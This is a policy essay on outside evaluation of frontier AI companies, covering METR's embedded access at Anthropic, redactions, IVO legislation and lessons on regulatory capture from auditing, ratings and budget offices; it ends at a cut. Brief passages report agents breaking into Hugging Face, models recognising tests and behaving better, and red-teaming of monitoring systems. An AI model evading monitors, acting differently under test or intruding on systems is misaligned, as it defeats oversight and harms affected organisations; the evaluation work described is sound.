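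Florida's arrangement avoids part of this dilemma by publishing the standards and running some of the tests on the firm's premises. A reviewer of AI specifications could similarly publish some of its material and withhold the rest. It could safely publish how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents, because knowing this does not by itself help a developer evade the limit. Publishing a full list of the accidents it simulates would be riskier, since the developer could prepare for those and neglect others.

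## Independent evaluators of AI companies

Outside organisations already test the most advanced AI models, but in most cases the developer decides whether to give them access, what they see and how much they may publish. The developer can also usually release a model whatever its evaluators think of it, whereas an insurer in Florida cannot justify its rates with a hurricane model that the state's commission has rejected. American states only began to give AI evaluators official status in 2026.

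### Who tests the models

Some evaluators are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are non-profits, such as METR and SecureBio. Commercial firms also evaluate AI companies, including Apollo Research, which also offers its own monitoring product, and the consultancy Accenture, through its specialist AI business, Faculty.

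METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations, some of them from Britain's AI Security Institute. It reports that it has taken no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably needs access to models more than money.

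In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later repeated the exercise at OpenAI and found weaknesses there too.

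Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model with harmful goals could do damage inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company supervises the model, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo adds that final testing could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to win more of this work itself, but its argument holds regardless of who does the evaluating.

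*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on very tight deadlines.

### Checking a company's own rating

Developers rate the risks of their own models, and outside evidence can support or contradict those ratings. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about two models that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber risk. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

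The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A test like this shows what a model can do, but not how often real attacks would succeed. The institute measured the models' skill but did not review OpenAI's decisions about how much skill counts as "Critical" and what should follow.

METR has twice disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI will speed up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

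The second disagreement concerned the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

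Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once AI doubles the speed of its research. Its best estimate of the speedup is 1.97 times, but the true figure could easily be 1.5 or 2.5. The evidence cannot settle whether the promise now applies, so the answer depends on whether the company would rather add the safeguards too early or too late. A reader who sees only "less than 2" will not know that the company made this choice.

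### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also joined a White House accord whose signatories promised to work with independent evaluators.

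A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The METR team had six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors good choices but finds that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it mentioned its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's stronger promise, which nobody outside the company could enforce.

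The comparison with banking has the same weakness. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. For its largest published assessment of Anthropic, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

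From this they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

### What the evaluators may publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets.

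Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. According to METR, it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

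Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This protects its business but also serves a safety purpose, since the assessment was about the dangers of AI research moving too fast. The problem is that Anthropic itself decided which passages qualified. Britain's drug appraisal institute also redacts confidential figures, but a committee that has seen them then makes a decision that binds the health service. METR saw the evidence too, but its conclusions are not binding, and readers have to trust a judgement they cannot check.

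METR's right to describe the gaps is still valuable because, without it, readers could not have known whether a conclusion had little evidence behind it or strong evidence that Anthropic had removed.

### Money, jobs and friendships

Accenture's position is more awkward than METR's because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government money would be a better way to pay evaluators, but that neither was available. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming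 tool.

On the same day, the AI EvaluatorForum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company they examine. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and Anthropic's right to redact METR's reports is hard to reconcile with the first.

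An evaluator can also be close to a company without taking its money. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared staff and donors across the forum's members. The head of one member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

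In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman finds that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules do not cover an evaluator's recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. They also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of another invitation. Bak-Coleman regards the evaluations as clearly captured. That goes further than the evidence about jobs and donors, which shows how evaluators could be influenced but not that any finding changed as a result. The rules do have gaps, though, and the forum could close the one on job offers by adding a sentence.

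### The case for letting companies choose

There are good practical reasons to let companies pick their evaluators for now. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. If a public agency assigned evaluators today, it would have to send many of the same people or less capable ones.

Companies also have reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A rival or a foreign government that wanted Anthropic's secrets might find a small evaluator easier to break into than Anthropic.

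Voluntary access has also come sooner than audits required by American law. METR staff were already working inside Anthropic in August 2026, before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic announced their employee-like access about a month after the pledge. The first American law to mandate annual audits will not require any until 2028.

METR's record is perhaps the strongest argument against the fear that evaluators who criticise a company won't be invited back. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. But Anthropic was under close public scrutiny, and Amodei had named METR in his pledge, so dropping it would have been embarrassing. A less famous evaluator lacks this protection, because the public may never hear that a company didn't invite it back.

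### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a licensed or state-designated outside body that checks AI systems against stated criteria. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an unsigned handout promoting the idea, proposes that a government decide which outcomes it wants after hearing from the public. IVOs would then write the technical criteria for judging whether a company has achieved those outcomes, and test the models of companies that volunteer. A model that passed would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that lost its independence from the industry would lose its licence.

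The 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have rewarded developers of certified models with immunity from civil claims over harm those models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme, in which no developer has to hire an IVO. The California Senate expects the scheme to begin on 1 January. To become an IVO, an organisation must show a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

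Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Illinois has gone furthest by requiring annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of those companies, but the law does not name an agency to designate them. Virginia has ordered a study, and an Ohio bill would license IVOs that choose which risks to assess.

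Congress has two main proposals. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, provides for audits twice a year by IVOs licensed by CAISI. It would also protect the IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, and override some state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

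Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Under it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to prove its case in court before blocking a model.

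| Law or proposal | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who turns it into test criteria | Who may act on a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | The legislature, through state law | The IVO, with methods it has documented | State authorities, if the developer broke a law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state, through risk standards | The approved IVOs | Courts, where a verified company can use its result as evidence |
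| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, which names catastrophic risk | The auditor | State authorities |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | The IVO, which picks the risks | The IVO | The attorney general, but only against the IVO |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress, which names catastrophic risk | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Federal authorities |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Congress, which names catastrophic risk | CAISI, which develops standards, and the IVOs | Federal authorities |
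| Anthropic's draft | Congress, by adopting the draft's threshold | The evaluator | The federal government, through a court |

None of these schemes lets an auditor or IVO punish a developer, so a bad result matters only if a public authority or a court takes it up. Kalkar and colleagues favor this limit and describe an IVO's findings as "evidence, not verdicts".

Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of expert oversight. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, found that 67 per cent of respondents had a positive impression of them and 56 per cent would trust independent experts to develop safeguards for AI. Fathom has an obvious interest in these answers, and few people can have had a settled view of IVOs before a pollster described them. A 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, which has no such interest, found 86 per cent in favour of compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI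 developers, even if they slowed development. Respondents were not asked who should write the standards or how much risk they should allow.

### Value choices in the test criteria

An outcome such as "safe for children" leaves the IVOs a lot to decide beyond engineering, although the promotional handout promises a "technical and non-arbitrary system of standards", as though the government would already have settled the values.

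Suppose a state requires that a chatbot must not encourage children to harm themselves. An IVO runs n test conversations. If the chatbot fails in a share p of all such conversations, the chance that the IVO sees no failure is

(1 − p)^n

A chatbot that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. A clean result in 300 tests therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 1 per cent. To rule out rates above 0.1 per cent, the IVO needs about 3,000 clean tests. If children have 100,000 conversations of this kind a month, the first standard could let through 1,000 failures a month and the second 100. The state never said which was acceptable, so the IVO decides when it chooses how many tests to run. It also decides which kinds of children to simulate, and a chatbot that is safe for most teenagers may be dangerous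 for the few who are already in distress.

Two IVOs can honestly make these choices differently. One might check the chemical plant's AI against the slope-1 limit, which it meets, and another against the slope-2 limit, which it fails. If developers choose their own verifier, they will tend to choose the first IVO, just as Florida's insurers can pick whichever accepted hurricane model suits them. An IVO with stricter criteria would lose business.

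Anthropic's draft sets the harm at 50 or more deaths, but the word "imminent" leaves open a similar choice about how likely that harm must be. Britain's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 a year. If an evaluator found a one in 100 chance each year of an AI-enabled attack that killed 50 people, the risk would be 50 times the British limit. The evaluator, and later a court, would still have to judge whether the harm was "imminent".

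Kalkar and colleagues would take some of this discretion away from IVOs. They want lawmakers to define the risks and a standards body to set the criteria IVOs test against, with any value judgements stated openly. That would stop developers from seeking out IVOs with lenient criteria. But it would give the hard choices to a standards body that most voters know little about, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

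### Narrow focus and a shared outlook

Most of the laws and bills focus on a few large developers and on catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues think this is a mistake, because harm also depends on how people use a model. A company might use one model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an independent check. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people would not reach Anthropic's threshold of 50 deaths, and might not cause $1 billion in damage either.

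The authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, and two of them run a project for testing it in everyday use, so they would benefit from a broader remit, but their point about hiring tools is sound. The case for putting catastrophes first is that nobody can undo them or compensate the dead, while a rejected applicant can at least sue under existing employment law. But anyone who limits an evaluation system to catastrophes is already making that judgement about priorities.

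Evaluators and developers may also overlook the same things because they think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which found that the two often share friends, professional networks and schools of thought about AI risk, and warned of a "monoculture". If everyone involved believes that losing control of AI is the greatest danger, they will test for it carefully but may never ask what other risks they should test for. Critics of the UN's AI panel have also raised this worry. An evaluator who owns shares can sell them or step aside, but it is much harder to say what one with a strong opinion should do. Kalkar and colleagues leave that question to further research.

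### A common fund

Their answer to financial pressure is more developed. Companies that pay for their own evaluations can look for a lenient evaluator, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund instead. One public or non-profit body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. A separately governed administrator would hold the money, assign an IVO to each evaluation and pay the IVO.

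IVOs would bid by submitting a plan stating the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. The administrator would check each bidder's competence before comparing prices, and would rotate the work among those who qualified. A company could object to an IVO with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not request a particular one. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

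Parts of this already exist in other fields. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors. In air pollution research, the Health Effects Institute takes money from both the EPA and the motor industry, but independent committees judge the work.

A fund alone would not give evaluators access, so Kalkar and colleagues add an arbitrator who could make binding rulings on disputes over what a company must show. If evidence were still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, and the company could not count this as a pass. This is clearly better than giving the company the final say.

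The plan is weaker on publication. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get only a short statement of the result and its limits, and anonymous findings drawn from many evaluations. Someone asking how many test failures an IVO had tolerated might learn less than METR's redacted assessment revealed about Anthropic. The plan also depends on several institutions that don't exist yet, and whoever appoints the administrator would have influence over every evaluation.

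### What Meta's trust secures

A company can also limit its own power over its reviewers without a law requiring it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million for six years. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, employs the board's members under contract. Ending a member's contract early requires the consent of separate trustees who serve fixed terms.

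Under these arrangements, Meta cannot take back money it has already given or dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling, which is better protection than America's air quality advisers have. But $130 million over six years is about $22 million a year, and the board needs more when it runs out. Meta has topped up the trust, most recently promising additional money in May 2026, but it is free to stop, so the board must still think about future funding.

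An AI company could put five years of evaluation fees into a similar trust. Accenture could then publish a damaging report in the second year without risking its fee for the third. The trust would do much less for METR, which takes no money from Anthropic. METR depends on access to Anthropic's computers, staff and unpublished data, which Anthropic could not hand over to trustees.

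## What kept these bodies independent and what captured them

Someone who wants a favourable review can try to control the reviewers' income, choose who the reviewers are, rely on an outlook they already share, or fix the question and assumptions they work from. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against another. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic decides what METR can see. The evidence is strongest for money, because economists have tested its influence in a large experiment.

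### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the "intent and action" of the industry itself. This standard is meant to be more demanding than common usage, in which people often call a regulator captured simply because it has done something an industry likes. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

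Much of the well-known evidence of regulatory capture does not prove that it happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of federal railway regulation. Olney expected the regulator to take the railways' view increasingly as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, records only a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter.

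They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are more common. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They expect most capture to be weak.

The hardest part of identifying capture is defining the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The higher threshold for British medicines, which followed pressure from drug companies, shows a weakness in this approach. If the public interest is to get as much health as possible from the NHS budget, there is a good case that this was capture, though probably weak capture, since a health service with no appraisal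 would likely pay even more. Ministers say that exports and investment are also in the public interest. The statutes can't settle this, because the government changed the regulations to allow the new threshold, and an industry that gets the law changed will pass any test based on the law.

Carpenter and Moss write mainly about capture by industry, but other interests can capture a regulator too. Expert bodies often face more pressure from the politicians who control them than from the companies they examine. An accusation of political capture needs the same three kinds of evidence.

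### An experiment with factory auditors

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution in the air and waste water. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Around 2009 a typical fee was 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

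*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. From all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, they randomly selected about half for a new system that lasted two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

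The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, who reported that 93 per cent of the plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

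Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Part of this fall comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties for plants that exceeded a limit many times over, so honest reports made plants cleaner where the regulator was likely to act on them.

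Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts together and had too few plants to test them separately. The parts also depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if a plant can still choose a lenient one, and repeat measurements do little if an auditor needs the plant's goodwill to be hired again. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. The experiment therefore supports paying AI evaluators from a common fund in combination with assigning and checking them, but it does not show that the fund would work alone.

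These results should apply fairly well to the factual parts of an AI review. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot passed 300 tests, somebody else can rerun a sample of them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among an evaluator's ordinary cases.

The engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney again and compare the two numbers, but no measurement can settle a value choice such as the slope of a limit on large accidents. A bonus for accuracy would therefore reward reviewers for agreeing with whoever decided which answers were correct. Random assignment would stop a developer from seeking out a lenient reviewer, but it could also make approval depend on chance. If half the reviewers used slope 1 and half used slope 2, a system that passed under only one of them would have an even chance of approval. To prevent this, somebody would have to choose one slope for all reviewers.

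### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a forecast, so events can eventually show whether it was too generous, but often only after investors have lost money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

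The collapse alone doesn't prove that the banks' money distorted the ratings, because the agencies may have been as wrong about house prices as everyone else. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with findings that are hard to explain by honest error alone. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal monitoring team had judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented rating team, and that the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

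This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the fees at random, but it supports the same conclusion. Reforms after the crisis did not change the basic arrangement. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment after a disappointing rating, but the issuer could still take its next security to another agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform in any field that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

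### A 15-year appointment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to the post.

This choice matters because GAO's comptroller general can sue the administration if it illegally withholds money that Congress has approved. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that nobody else may have standing to do so, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026). GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration illegally withheld funds. The White House budget office, where Ueland works, disputes those findings. If the Senate confirms him, he will decide whether to sue the administration he served.

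Congress is supposed to help select the candidates through a bipartisan process. Democratic leaders complained that they had less than 24 hours to submit names, shortly before Republicans were due to give up control of Congress. A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the process altogether (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*).

Ueland has relevant experience: he spent much of his career as a Senate aide working on budgets. He promised to oversee the administration and said he had hardly discussed the job with his boss, Russell Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). A Senate committee then advanced the nomination, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was keeping it out of a planned single vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

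The nomination is not yet capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because GAO's conduct hasn't changed. Capture might be hard to prove later, because GAO has not sued under its acting head, even though members of both parties have urged it to. If Ueland became comptroller general and never sued, outsiders would struggle to tell whether loyalty to the president was the reason.

A long term is meant to free an auditor from worrying about the next appointment. But it protects a partisan as well as an independent auditor, so the original selection matters a great deal. Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) warns that Ueland's confirmation would put GAO's independence at risk for the full 15 years. Each new administration can replace the EPA's air quality advisers, so appointments there may not last long, whether they are good or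 bad.

### Shared outlook

Reviewers may favour a company even if it has never paid or appointed them. The legal scholar Kwak calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of high status, and people they know socially.

Experiments support parts of this. Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army assigned platoons at random. In another experiment, researchers gave some players a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered them more money. These experiments show that group membership and status can influence people for no good reason, but not how much either influences a bank regulator whose decisions affect millions of customers.

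Kwak's evidence from banking is more suggestive than conclusive. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials who met lobbyists were often meeting people with careers like their own. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator, which typically kept staff at large banks permanently. This is only one anecdote, but METR's embedded team at Anthropic could come to identify with its hosts in the same way.

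Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Before the financial crisis, respectable economists argued that lighter regulation would make credit cheaper and easier to get. A regulator who agreed with them may have been persuaded by the argument rather than influenced by the industry. Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet the strict definition of capture, since it can also operate where the industry's position is a plausible reading of the public interest. He still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against bribery and similar rewards.

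The Gujarat experiment offers some reason for optimism, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully under different rules. But the researchers also assigned auditors to plants at random, which broke up many existing relationships, so the experiment cannot show whether money mattered more than familiarity. Kalkar and colleagues ask AI evaluators for a record that links each finding to its evidence, so that others can challenge it. They do not ask for evaluators without opinions, which would be unrealistic.

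### Control of the question

Politicians can capture an expert body by setting its assumptions, without bribing or replacing anyone. In 2025 the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee chose the baseline for an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and left its staff in place. British ministers likewise took control of the threshold that NICE's committees apply and left the committees alone.

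Checking the reviewers' work will not reveal this kind of control. When Duflo and colleagues saw many readings just below the pollution limits, they considered whether industry had persuaded the regulator to set limits that most plants could just meet. They ruled this out because the repeat measurements did not cluster just below the limits. But if industry had influenced the limits, the auditors could have reported honestly and the repeat measurements would have matched theirs. The experiment would have shown no problem, even though people living nearby would still have breathed polluted air.

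Changing an assumption can, however, leave unusually clear evidence. The Senate's new baseline had a date and a named author, and CBO's second estimate showed how much difference it made. Assumptions that nobody has recently changed are harder to notice. For example, the discount rates in climate models favoured later carbon removal without any minister having to ask for it.

### Seven bodies compared

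The table compares one reviewer from each of the seven cases. It leaves out the Dutch planning bureau, which shares the second case with Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and the UN's AI panel, which shares the third with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| Body | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Who sets the assumptions | What reviewers can see | What they can publish | Response to unwelcome findings |
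| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBO | Congressional leaders | Congress | Congress, mostly by standing law | Tax records and other confidential data | Their own estimates | The Senate used its chairman's baseline, and CBO published a second score |
| OBR | The Chancellor, with MPs' consent | The Treasury | The OBR, but it must accept stated policy | Government information | Their own forecasts | A chancellor declined a forecast in 2022, and Parliament later tightened the law |
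| IPCC | A bureau that governments elect | Governments | Authors and outside modelling teams | Published research | Full chapters, but governments approve the summary | Governments cut figures from the 2014 summary |
| EPA's air committee | The head of EPA | EPA | EPA and the committee, in discussion | EPA's reviews of the research | Advice that EPA must answer | New administrations dismissed all the members in 2021 and 2025 |
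| NICE | NICE, for its committees | Government and company fees | Companies and NICE, but ministers control the threshold | The company's working model | Reports without confidential prices | The threshold rose after pressure from companies and the US government |
| Florida's hurricane commission | Several state officials | The state | The commission, through its standards | Code and data at the firm's offices | Votes and reasons, but not trade secrets | RMS withdrew its model but kept selling the forecast to reinsurers |
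| METR | METR, if a company invites it | Donors | METR, but companies set their own risk thresholds | What the company allows | Conclusions, with company redactions | Anthropic gave METR more access after public criticism |

All seven bodies have a weak point. NICE and the Florida commission examine companies' own models most closely, probably because companies need their approval. METR has no comparable leverage over Anthropic.

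### Why the bodies survived

Legal independence explains less than one might expect about which bodies stayed independent. CBO's director has little legal protection, but the office has lasted for half a century. NICE had legal control of its own methods until ministers changed the regulations, less than four months after the trade deal was announced. Legal duties on the people who receive the advice have sometimes worked better. For example, EPA's duty to respond to its air quality advisers remained in force after those advisers were gone.

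Reputation has helped too. News reports in 2025 led with CBO's own estimate, and the OBR's forecasts kept their standing after the leak. But wide respect for NICE did not protect its threshold. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since an office gains much of its reputation by surviving for a long time.

More of the cases fit the explanation that a body is protected when others need its findings. Congress needs budget figures of its own, a chancellor needs investors to believe the Budget, and Florida's insurers cannot justify their rates without an accepted model. The explanation also fits the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995 by ending its funding. The office's reports were well regarded, but Congress could pass any bill without one.

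However, politicians can need an expert body's findings without respecting its judgement. The Senate and the British government both kept their experts and changed the assumptions. Politicians who depend on an expert body have good reason to change the assumptions rather than abolish the body.

An expert body's judgement seems safest when its findings are also used by someone outside the control of those it reviews. Opposition senators used CBO's second estimate, and judges used the air committee's advice. METR also has readers outside Anthropic, but they cannot check the redacted evidence.

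This explanation is only a hypothesis, because seven hand-picked cases cannot test it adequately. All seven bodies still exist, and the one closed office was added afterwards as an example. Even if each of the six features in the table had only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and seven bodies could cover at most seven of them. All except the IPCC are American or British, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic is only months old. Choosing both the cases and the explanation also usually makes it possible to fit one to the other. A fairer test would include every fiscal council or advisory committee founded in a given period, including those that closed, and record who relied on each one before checking what became of it.

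## Whether expert scrutiny is democratic accountability

An expert body can be independent without being democratic. Voters did not choose METR, and they cannot dismiss the committees of NICE, Britain's drug appraisal institute. Such a body acts on behalf of citizens when it examines a value choice, such as a developer's limit for large accidents, but it can be tough on the developer without being accountable to those citizens. Political theorists disagree about whether that is good enough.

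### Acting for people who cannot

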